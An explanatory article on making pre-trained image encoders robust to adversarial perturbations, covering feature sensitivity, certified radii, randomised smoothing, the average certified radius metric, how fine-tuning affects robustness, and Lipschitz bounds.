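# Pre-training robust encoders by penalising how far adversarial perturbations move their features

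## What does it mean for an encoder to be sensitive to adversarial perturbations?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A company or laboratory trains the encoder once on a large dataset, a stage called pre-training, and then publishes it or sells access to it as a cloud service. Other people can then use its feature vectors for their own tasks, for example by training only a small classifier to recognise traffic signs. This saves labels and computing time, but every such classifier inherits the encoder's weaknesses. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can move its feature vector far enough for the classifier to return a wrong label, a weakness researchers have studied for more than a decade.

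One remedy is to penalise how far adversarial perturbations can move the features during pre-training. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023) computed such a penalty from the encoder's weights in *REaaS* (Robust Encoder as a Service), then measured how large a perturbation classifiers built on the encoder could provably withstand.

### Encoders, heads and pre-training

An encoder f maps an input x to a feature vector f(x). A downstream classifier g, called the head, maps f(x) to a label, so the full prediction is g(f(x)). Heads are usually small. For example, Qu and colleagues put a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on an encoder that outputs 256 numbers per image. The simplest head is linear. It multiplies f(x) by a weight matrix to get one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers call a linear head on a frozen encoder a linear probe and often use its accuracy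 to judge how good the features are.

In supervised pre-training, a developer trains an ordinary classifier on labelled images, removes its output layer and keeps the rest as the encoder. Self-supervised pre-training needs no labels. A common form, contrastive learning, makes two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour shifts and flipping, then trains the encoder to give those copies similar feature vectors and copies of different images dissimilar ones.

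He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, introduced MoCo, the contrastive method to which Qu and colleagues later added their penalty. MoCo passes one copy of the image through the encoder to get a query q, and the other copy through a second network, the momentum encoder, to get the matching key k₊. A queue holds keys from earlier batches of images, and these serve as the mismatches. The loss for one image is

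ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(q, k₊)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(q, k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over the matching key and every key in the queue. The temperature τ, 0.07 in the original, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. This is the ordinary log loss of a classifier that has to pick the right key out of the whole collection. Gradient descent changes only the encoder. After each step the momentum encoder's weights become 99.9% their old values and 0.1% the encoder's, which keeps keys from different batches comparable.

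He and colleagues scale each output vector to length one before taking dot products, so sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and depends only on their directions. Multiplying every unscaled feature vector by ten therefore leaves the loss unchanged but increases the Euclidean distance between any two of them tenfold. The usual measures of an encoder's robustness are Euclidean, so a low contrastive loss does not by itself bound them.

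### Small changes, chosen to do damage

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ, limited in size, that is chosen to do the most harm, whereas cropping and colour shifts are random. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called the resulting inputs "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in the valid range.

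Adversarial changes lowered accuracy far more than random ones. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes of roughly 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. In a setup similar to how encoders are used today, Szegedy and colleagues also trained a car detector on the frozen features of a network that had learned, without labels, from about ten million YouTube images. Slight changes to pictures of cars made the detector miss them.

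Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ, so a limit on it restricts the total change. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a perturbation within an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

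A guarantee in one norm converts into a guarantee in the other. If an image has dim values (pixels times colour channels), then ‖δ‖₂ is at most √dim · ‖δ‖∞. A classifier that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation below R therefore withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation below R/√dim. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, dim is 3,072 and √dim is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of roughly 0.009, or a little over two brightness levels per value. The conversion is conservative because the classifier may also withstand larger ℓ∞ perturbations than those guaranteed to fit inside the ℓ2 ball.

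### Feature sensitivity

For an encoder, the natural quantity to watch is how far the feature vector can travel. The feature sensitivity of f at x, for perturbations up to size ε, is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂.

A toy encoder might multiply one input coordinate by 3 and another by 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.1 then moves the features by 0.3 if it lies along the first coordinate and by 0.05 if it lies along the second. The encoder's sensitivity is the maximum movement, 0.3. In a deep network, we can't read this maximum directly off the weights. An attack that searches for a perturbation δ that moves the features a lot may underestimate the maximum, while an upper bound, such as the product of the most each layer can stretch a change, may greatly overestimate it.

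Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, average this quantity over a dataset and call the result the adversarial sensitivity score. The score depends on the images as well as the network. One encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scored 2.75 on Intel Image, another set of photographs, and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The score also has no absolute meaning, because doubling all the features doubles it, even though a linear head with weights half as large would then make the same predictions. An encoder that gives every input the same feature vector has a sensitivity of zero but is useless, so any attempt to reduce sensitivity also has to keep the features informative.

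The definition mentions neither labels nor a head, so a provider can work on sensitivity before it knows what anyone will use the encoder for. There are good reasons to do so that early:

- Attackers do not need to know the task either. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) considers attackers who download a public encoder, craft perturbations against it and use them on any model built from it, including models whose owners have fine-tuned the encoder.
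- Customers often cannot repair the encoder. If it stays on the provider's server, as in the setting of Qu and colleagues, they can train only the head.
- Repairs at the encoder can spare work elsewhere. *Robust CLIP* (2024) retrains the widely used image encoder CLIP so that perturbed images keep features close to the original clean ones. Systems that already rely on CLIP can then take the new encoder without retraining their other parts.

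Ordinary encoders are sensitive to adversarial perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked classifiers built on eight frozen encoders, seven of them self-supervised. On ImageNet, the classifiers lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy. The most robust, built on a later version of MoCo, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, and the one with a supervised encoder fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. These figures are averages over many attacks, some of which apply a single perturbation to the whole dataset and do less damage. Against attacks tailored to each image, even the most robust classifier lost 54% of its accuracy.

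### Robust and provably robust

A classifier that survives one set of attacks may still fail against the next. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had looked sound. A certificate, by contrast, is a computation showing that no perturbation below a stated size can change the predicted label, whatever method an attacker uses.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier can be easy to certify but not robust. The distance from an input x to its decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where w and b are the classifier's weights and offset, so certifying it takes only simple arithmetic. But if w = (3, 4) and the score w·x + b is 0.05, that distance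 is only 0.01, and a perturbation slightly larger than that can change the label.

The certified radius of a classifier h at an input x is a number R for which there is proof that h(x+δ) = h(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R. The same definition works in feature space, where the perturbation is added to the features f(x) and h is the head alone. R is a lower bound on the true distance to the nearest change of label, so a small certified radius can mean that the classifier is fragile or only that the proof method gives a loose bound. The proof shows that the label is stable but not that it is correct, since a classifier can give the same wrong label to every input within distance R of x.

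### Two ways to compute a certificate

Bound propagation takes the ball of allowed perturbations around x and computes, layer by layer, bounds on the values that a perturbed input could produce. CROWN, the method that Qu and colleagues use, bounds each activation function above and below by linear functions, then combines these into linear lower and upper bounds on every class score. The extremes of a linear function over a ball are easy to calculate, since an ℓ2 perturbation of size r can change a function with coefficient vector a by at most r‖a‖₂. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the label cannot change, and the largest r that passes this check is the certified radius. The guarantee is deterministic, but the method needs access to all the weights, and its bounds tend to loosen with depth.

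Randomised smoothing, which needs no access to the network's weights, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label has probability at least p > 1/2 under this noise, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a probability of 0.99 gives 1.16. The proof considers the worst-case classifier consistent with p, whose decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to the perturbation. Shifting the input by δ lowers that classifier's probability of the top label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below this radius. Because p is unknown, Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound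 on it from 100,000 noisy copies, accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and abstained when the bound did not exceed one half. The guarantee covers only the voting classifier, and the underlying network may be as sensitive to adversarial perturbations as before.

### Scoring a whole test set

Certified accuracy at a size r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and certifies with a radius of at least r. Plotted against r, it gives a falling curve. The average certified radius, or ACR, compresses the curve into one number: the mean radius over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Take five test inputs:

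| Input | Label correct? | Certified radius | Contribution to ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | yes | 0 (no certificate) | 0 |
| E | no | 0.5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.0, so the ACR is 1.0/5 = 0.20. This equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. Certified accuracy is 0.6 for perturbation sizes up to 0.1, then 0.4 up to 0.3, then 0.2 up to 0.6, so the area is 0.06 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.20.

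Qu and colleagues are not quite consistent in how they define ACR. Their experimental set-up describes it as an average over the correctly classified test examples, which would give 1.0/4 = 0.25 for the table above. Their appendix proves that ACR equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve, which holds only if errors count as zero. The first version equals the second divided by the clean accuracy, so it raises the score most for classifiers that make many mistakes. The area version is standard. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, a method that trains smoothed classifiers for large radii, set the radius of a misclassified input to zero and averaged over the whole test set. Qu and colleagues also need this version when they treat ACR as a measure of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

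Even the standard version of ACR can mislead, because a classifier with a higher ACR can have lower certified accuracy at some radii. On the CIFAR-10 image set, with σ = 0.25, the MACER classifier of Zhai and colleagues had an ACR of 0.556, compared with 0.538 for a classifier trained on adversarial examples. But at a radius of 0.75, MACER had a certified accuracy of 43%, compared with 47% for the other classifier.

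Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, go further and argue that work on smoothing should stop using ACR. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, so a method can improve its ACR by neglecting hard inputs. Their extreme case is a classifier that always returns the same label. With two equally common classes, it is right half the time, and with 100,000 noisy copies, each correct answer has the maximum radius of about 3.8σ, which gives an ACR near 1.9σ. A classifier that gets every input right with p = 0.9 has an ACR of at most 1.28σ. Their argument concerns smoothing, but a constant classifier also inflates an ACR computed by bound propagation, since its label is provably stable at any radius. It is therefore safest to read ACR alongside accuracy on unperturbed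 inputs and certified accuracy at several perturbation sizes.

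## How does an encoder's sensitivity limit the classifier built on it?

Attackers perturb the input, but the head receives only the encoder's features. To guarantee that a perturbation of a given size won't change the classifier's label, we need to know how far it can move the features and how far they can move before the head changes its label.

### The composition rule

Suppose that, at an input x, the head g returns the same label for every feature vector closer than R_F to f(x). Suppose also that the encoder f stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every perturbation δ. If ‖δ‖₂ < R_F/L, the features move by less than R_F, so the classifier's label stays the same.

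The smallest L that works for all inputs is the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Any upper bound on that constant also gives a valid guarantee, but with a smaller radius.

If R_F = 0.8 and an encoder has five layers that can each at most double a distance, L is at most 2⁵ = 32 and the certified radius is 0.8/32 = 0.025. If each layer can instead stretch a distance by at most 1.2, L is at most 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49 and the radius is 0.32, about 13 times as large. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size 0.025 could change a single colour value by about 6 brightness levels out of 255, and one of size 0.32 could change it by about 82.

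This comparison assumes that R_F stays at 0.8, which a provider can't take for granted. Dividing all the features by ten divides L by ten, but it also brings every decision boundary ten times closer, so R_F/L stays the same. Pre-training has to reduce L by a larger factor than it reduces R_F. In the example, the less sensitive encoder has the higher ratio as long as its R_F stays above 0.025 × 2.49, or about 0.062.

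The rule is often pessimistic, because L is set by the worst direction at the worst input. The toy encoder, for example, multiplies the first input coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5. If the head uses only the second feature and changes its label once that feature has moved by 0.3, then R_F is 0.3 and L is 3, so the rule certifies a radius of 0.1. But an attacker would have to move the second input coordinate by 0.6, because the large stretch is in a direction that doesn't affect the head. High sensitivity therefore limits the robustness this rule can prove, but doesn't show that the classifier is fragile.

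A tighter version of the rule replaces L‖δ‖₂ with the feature sensitivity at x. No perturbation of size up to ε can change the label if none can move the features by R_F or more. Qu and colleagues use this version, with a computed upper bound on the sensitivity, to convert a customer's feature-space radius into an input-space radius.

### Two theorems for linear heads

Nern and colleagues proved two results of this kind for a linear head, one about the loss and one about the label. If W is the head's weight matrix and Wᵢ is its row for class i, then the score of class i is sᵢ = Wᵢ·f(x).

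The result about the loss compares the clean loss with the adversarial loss, which is the highest loss that any perturbation up to size ε can cause. Averaged over a dataset,

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C · N(W) · AS,

where AS is the adversarial sensitivity score, the average feature sensitivity over the same images. C is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the scores, and N(W) measures the size of the head's weights. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, C is 2 and N(W) is the length of the longest row of W.

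The proof starts with the change in the classifier's scores. If a perturbation moves an image's features by a vector v, the score of class i changes by Wᵢ·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so no score changes by more than N(W)·‖v‖₂. Cross-entropy equals log Σ exp(sᵢ) minus the score of the correct class. If no score changes by more than t, each of those two terms changes by at most t, so the loss changes by at most 2t. The perturbation that raises the loss most can't move the features further than the one that moves them most, so the largest feature movement limits the increase in loss for each image. Averaging over the images gives the bound.

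Nern and colleagues also extended the bound from a fixed dataset to the distribution that the images come from. This adds a term C₂·√(ln(2/ρ)/2n), where C₂ is an upper limit on the loss, n is the number of images and ρ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, the term is about 0.014·C₂. The argument requires images drawn independently of the classifier, so a customer should choose images that were not used in training it.

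A bound on the average loss does not tell a customer which labels are safe. For that, Nern and colleagues give a sufficient condition. If the classifier predicts class y at x, no perturbation up to size ε can change the label as long as

max ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖₂ < min over j ≠ y of (s_y − s_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂.

The right-hand side is the normalised margin, which is the predicted class's lead over each other class j divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖₂, the most that lead can shrink per unit of feature movement. If the features move by v, the lead changes by (W_y − W_j)·v, so by Cauchy–Schwarz it shrinks by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖₂·‖v‖₂. The lead therefore stays positive as long as ‖v‖₂ is below the margin. For example, if W_y − W_j = (3, 4) and the lead is 4, the margin is 4/5 = 0.8.

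For a linear head, the normalised margin is also the exact distance from f(x) to the nearest decision boundary, so it is the largest possible R_F. The margin condition is therefore the composition rule with this R_F and the sensitivity measured at x. Unlike the AS score, the condition does not depend on the scale of the features, because rescaling them multiplies both sides by the same factor.

### An attack cannot supply the certificate

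Both results involve the true maximum movement of the features. Nern and colleagues estimated this maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that here repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that increases the feature movement, while keeping the perturbation within the size limit. Another perturbation may move the features further, so the estimate is only a lower bound on the sensitivity.

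Certifying a prediction requires an upper bound on how far any allowed perturbation can move the features. Suppose the normalised margin is 0.8 and the attack moves the features by 0.7. The image appears robust because the movement is smaller than the margin, but a perturbation that the attack missed might move the features by 0.9 and change the label. Nern and colleagues suggest deriving guarantees for downstream classifiers from attacks on the encoder, but this works only if a proven upper bound replaces the attack's result. An AS score estimated by attack is a useful diagnostic, but it does not certify robustness.

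### Heads that are not linear

The composition rule holds for any head, provided that someone can compute R_F. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, extended the loss bound to any head whose loss changes by at most M_C per unit of movement in the features. In place of the AS score they use an adversarial contrastive loss, which is low when an attacked image keeps features similar to those of its clean version and dissimilar to those of other images. The gap between adversarial and clean loss is then at most

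M_C · √(2 − 2τ(ln(M+1) − ℓ_adv)),

where ℓ_adv is the adversarial contrastive loss, M the number of other images in the comparison and τ the temperature. The square root bounds the distance between two vectors of length one, so the result suits encoders whose features all have that length.

The bound is weak at the low temperatures common in contrastive learning. With τ = 0.07 and 255 other images, a contrastive loss of zero still allows a gap of 1.1·M_C. That is more than half of 2·M_C, the largest gap any encoder could produce, because two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart. In practice, developers also estimate the adversarial contrastive loss by running attacks, so the objection to the AS score applies here too.

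A large head can affect robustness more than the encoder beneath it. Çağatan and colleagues built a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, on each of their eight frozen encoders. Under attack, the score fell by 73% to 78% with every encoder, and they found no strong correlation with robustness on ImageNet. They suspect that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers.

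### How tight are the bounds in practice?

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two public encoders that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples, one with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one with ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained linear heads on it for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image. They ran 20-step PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so AS scores and accuracies are not directly comparable between the two encoders. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier still labelled correctly under attack.

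| Pre-training data | Task | AS score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
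| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the margin condition survived the attack, as the theorem implies, but most images that survived did not meet it. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, 42.2% of images survived and only 13.4% met the condition. (An appendix table for the same setting gives 11.3%, without explaining the difference.) Both figures may be too high. A stronger attack might break some of the 42.2%, and because the attack underestimates sensitivity, some of the 13.4% may not meet the condition. So even a perfect bound on the sensitivity could certify this classifier on at most about 13% of images through the margin condition, although its encoder was adversarially trained.

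The loss bound is even looser. For the same classifier, the longest row of W had length 4.4, so the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 ≈ 8.6, but the attack raised it by 0.74. Across the six cases, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise.

The AS score did rank encoders sensibly in a separate regression test. Nern and colleagues trained a small network to predict the orientation of simple shapes, then trained linear heads on its features to predict each shape's size, orientation and position. The AS score was 29.3 with random weights, 23.8 after ordinary training and 2.3 after adversarial training. Relative to the size of the head's weights, adversarial attacks raised the error by 1.2 to 3.3 with the ordinary encoder and by at most 0.1 with the adversarially trained one.

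Nern and colleagues argue for keeping the head's weights small because N(W) appears in the loss bound. In the CIFAR-10 case, a penalty on the weights reduced the longest row from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because halving all of a head's weights shrinks its scores and can reduce the rise in loss without changing any predicted label or normalised margin. An attacker would still succeed on exactly the same images.

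### When the customer's images differ from the pre-training images

In the table, the classifier built on the ImageNet encoder labelled 87% of clean Fashion-MNIST images correctly but none under attack, even with perturbations limited to 1/255. The encoder's AS score was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, about twice as high on Intel Image, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, and about 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training had reduced the encoder's sensitivity around images like those it was trained on, but not around Fashion-MNIST's small pictures, which were enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels.

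Nern and colleagues therefore suggest computing the score on unlabelled images from both datasets before training a head. Robustness will probably transfer if the two scores are similarly low, and probably won't if the score on the new images is much higher. A guarantee based on the Lipschitz constant L has an advantage here because L covers all inputs, including images unlike the pre-training data, though R_F still depends on the image and the head.

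The score is only a rough guide, though. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels instead of 256 by 256, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while the AS score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. At 64 by 64 pixels the score fell further, to 8.2, but robust accuracy dropped back to 48% because clean accuracy had fallen to 64%. Part of the improvement over 256 by 256 may come from a weaker attack, because with the same limit on the change to each pixel value, halving the side of an image halves the largest possible ℓ2 perturbation.

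A gentler test shows the same pattern without changing the dataset or size. Nern and colleagues trained heads on increasingly corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, using the encoder pre-trained on the original images. With the strongest zoom blur, clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.9%, while robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5% and the AS score rose from 0.84 to 1.20. Gaussian noise reduced clean accuracy by about as much, but robust accuracy fell only to 40.9% and the AS score rose only to 0.95.

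### What fine-tuning does

So far the encoder has stayed frozen, but customers who have its weights often fine-tune it, continuing to train some or all of the weights on their own images. Nern and colleagues used only clean images to compare a linear probe, full fine-tuning, and a third method that trains the head first and then fine-tunes everything. The table gives robust accuracy, with the AS score after training in brackets.

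| Pre-training data | Task | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 42.2% (0.98) | 3.9% (8.93) | 1.4% (6.44) |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 56.2% (2.11) | 40% (6.68) | 36% (4.27) |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 56.8% (1.05) | 7.5% (6.86) | 27.1% (3.02) |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.8% (15.7) | 38.4% (12.6) | 44.5% (9.8) |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 0% (53.2) | 63.5% (9.0) | 73.9% (5.1) |
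| ImageNet | Intel Image | 85.3% (2.7) | 85.8% (3.8) | 85.9% (3.9) |

Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder removed much of the robustness it had gained from adversarial pre-training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9% as the AS score rose ninefold. With the ImageNet encoder, by contrast, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy on the two datasets where the frozen encoder had done badly. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 0% to 63.5%, or to 73.9% when the head was trained first.

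These results make sense if fine-tuning replaces the encoder's behaviour on the new images. Clean training could then reduce robustness in an encoder whose sensitivity was already low, while training on the new images lowered sensitivity that had been very high. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high AS score before transfer may indicate when fine-tuning is the better choice. This rule of thumb is plausible, but it rests on six cases and two encoders.

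Evidence from ordinary encoders, which have had no adversarial training, also suggests that a frozen encoder's sensitivity is a poor predictor of its sensitivity after fine-tuning. Across the eight encoders tested by Çağatan and colleagues, the share of accuracy lost under attack on ImageNet closely predicted the share lost by linear probes on other datasets, with a correlation of 0.94. For attacks tailored to each image, the correlation was 0.88 with linear probes but only 0.36 after fine-tuning, and the average loss was 60% with linear probes and 49% after fine-tuning. For attacks that apply one perturbation to every image, the correlation was still 0.93 after fine-tuning. Eight encoders are a small sample for estimating correlations, but the contrast is large.

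Robustness also depends on how long the customer trains. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked an ordinary vision transformer's robustness to attacks with a limit of 1/255 while fine-tuning it with seven methods. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in about 250 classes, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. They argue that early training fits the new, randomly initialised weights to useful features the encoder already has, while later training adds predictive but fragile ones.

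Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also found that linear probes and full fine-tuning gave below-average trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. Methods that changed a small part of the network did better, and the best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 adjusted only the offsets that each layer adds to its output. This is consistent with the good results for linear probes on the CIFAR-100 encoder of Nern and colleagues, because an ordinary encoder has little robustness for a frozen network to preserve.

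Customers can also fine-tune on attacked images. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared a single-step attack with PGD on Caltech256. With full fine-tuning, the single-step attack gave a peak robust accuracy no more than 3.2 percentage points lower than PGD's at the four smaller attack sizes. Its lower compute requirement can make adversarial fine-tuning practical, but the resulting robustness is again measured by attack and not certified.

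### Why a guarantee lapses when the weights change

A proof that an encoder stretches distances by at most L applies only to the encoder's current weights. Training a new head on the frozen encoder leaves those weights unchanged, so the bound holds for any head, and each user just has to compute R_F, the distance from the features f(x) to the nearest decision boundary. Fine-tuning produces a different encoder f′, which may have a larger Lipschitz constant, and its features f′(x) lie at new distances from new decision boundaries. Both R_F and L then have to be recomputed before the ratio R_F/L can be used.

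Part of the guarantee can still hold after fine-tuning if the changes to the weights are small and their size is known. Suppose the proof bounds L by multiplying the layers' stretch factors, where a layer's stretch factor is the most it can stretch a vector. When fine-tuning adds a matrix Δ to a layer's weight matrix A, the layer's new stretch factor is at most that of A plus that of Δ. For ten layers that each have a factor of 1 and each receive a change with a factor of 0.1, the bound on L rises from 1 to 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6. With R_F still at 0.8, the certified radius falls from 0.8 to 0.31. Because the increases multiply across layers, modest changes to a deep encoder can remove most of the certified radius.

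*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes certificates that could supply such measurements. They can be used to verify that the change to each block of weights has a limited size, a limited rank or a limited number of altered entries. Only the limit on size helps here, because it bounds the change's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which is never smaller than the stretch factor. A change of rank one, or to a single weight, can still be arbitrarily large, so the fine-tuning method LoRA, which restricts updates to low rank, gives no protection by itself.

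Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the verification before an update rather than after it. They compute a region of weights, such as a range for each weight, and prove that every network in the region meets a stated requirement. A developer can then fine-tune by any method and move the result back to the nearest point in the region, without repeating the verification. The requirement could in principle be adversarial robustness, but in their experiments it was accuracy on an earlier task. Their bounds loosen with depth, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In their CIFAR-10 test, they fine-tuned only the final linear layer after the first task, so the encoder's sensitivity could not have changed.

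Other researchers accept that a changed network needs a new proof and try to reduce the computation it takes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) defines *incremental verification* as speeding up the verification of one network by reusing results from another with the same architecture and similar weights. Many verifiers split a hard problem into cases, such as whether a given neuron is on or off, and bound each case separately. The case splits that worked for the old network are a good starting point for the new one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lists IVAN and FANC as tools of this kind. FANC transfers bounds on the values inside a network to approximate copies of it.

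The savings depend heavily on the network. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that store a template, which is a proven range of values at an intermediate layer. If a later query produces values inside that range, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If the template is stored after the second of seven layers and half of all queries match it, the verifier avoids at most 36% of the work, before subtracting the work of making and checking templates.

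A template that covers many different queries must be wide, and a wide template is often too imprecise to prove anything. Das and colleagues found that matching rates varied so much that templates sometimes slowed verification down. Their method, which decides where to put templates and whether to use them, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier one. They tested reuse between queries on the same network, which had seven layers of 200 neurons each. Reuse after fine-tuning is probably harder because the network has changed too.

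In *Sparse Transfer Learning Accelerates and Enhances Certified Robustness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) sped up certification by randomised smoothing by changing only a few weights during fine-tuning. They pre-trained a network on CIFAR-10 without labels, then fine-tuned it to classify the same images. To certify the fine-tuned network, they reused each layer's stored outputs from pre-training for the noisy copies of the images and computed only the contribution of the changed weights. Updating 1% of the weights saved 77.6% of the verification time and gave a certified accuracy of 55.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. Updating 16% raised certified accuracy to 60.3% but saved only 10.2% of the time. Updating all the weights gave 61.2% and saved no time.

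The shortcut works only when pre-training and the new task share the same images. Once one layer's output changes, the next layer receives a different input, so its stored output no longer applies. The sum is an approximation unless the method also carries the difference through all the unchanged weights, which would use up much of the time the shortcut saves. A smoothing certificate is valid only for the network that classified the noisy copies.

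Li, Chen and colleagues found that unconstrained sparse updates did not preserve the pre-trained network's robustness. They had expected the updates to preserve it because most of the network's weights stayed the same. They added a training penalty that keeps the bounds on each neuron's values close to those from pre-training.

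## How can the worst-case change in features be bounded?

No practical algorithm finds the largest possible feature movement for every encoder, so researchers use upper bounds. The simplest is the product of the layers' stretch factors, where a layer's stretch factor is the most it can magnify a change in its input. Qu and colleagues penalise this product during pre-training.

### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

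Most image encoders use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero (the neuron is off) and leaves positive ones unchanged (the neuron is on). Around a given input, the network acts as one linear map plus an offset as long as no neuron switches on or off. The matrix of that map is the Jacobian, which gives the change in each feature per unit change in each input value. Its spectral norm is the most the network can stretch a small change to that input, and the network's Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all inputs.

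The difficulty is the number of on/off patterns. A single layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹). If the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, each pattern has an input that produces it.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. They started from the known NP-hard problem of choosing numbers σ₁, …, σₙ between 0 and 1 to maximise a sum of squares Σ(hᵢ·σ)². They then built a two-layer network whose squared Jacobian norm equals that sum, with σ representing the neurons' on/off states. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing Lipschitz constants would therefore also solve the original problem in polynomial time.

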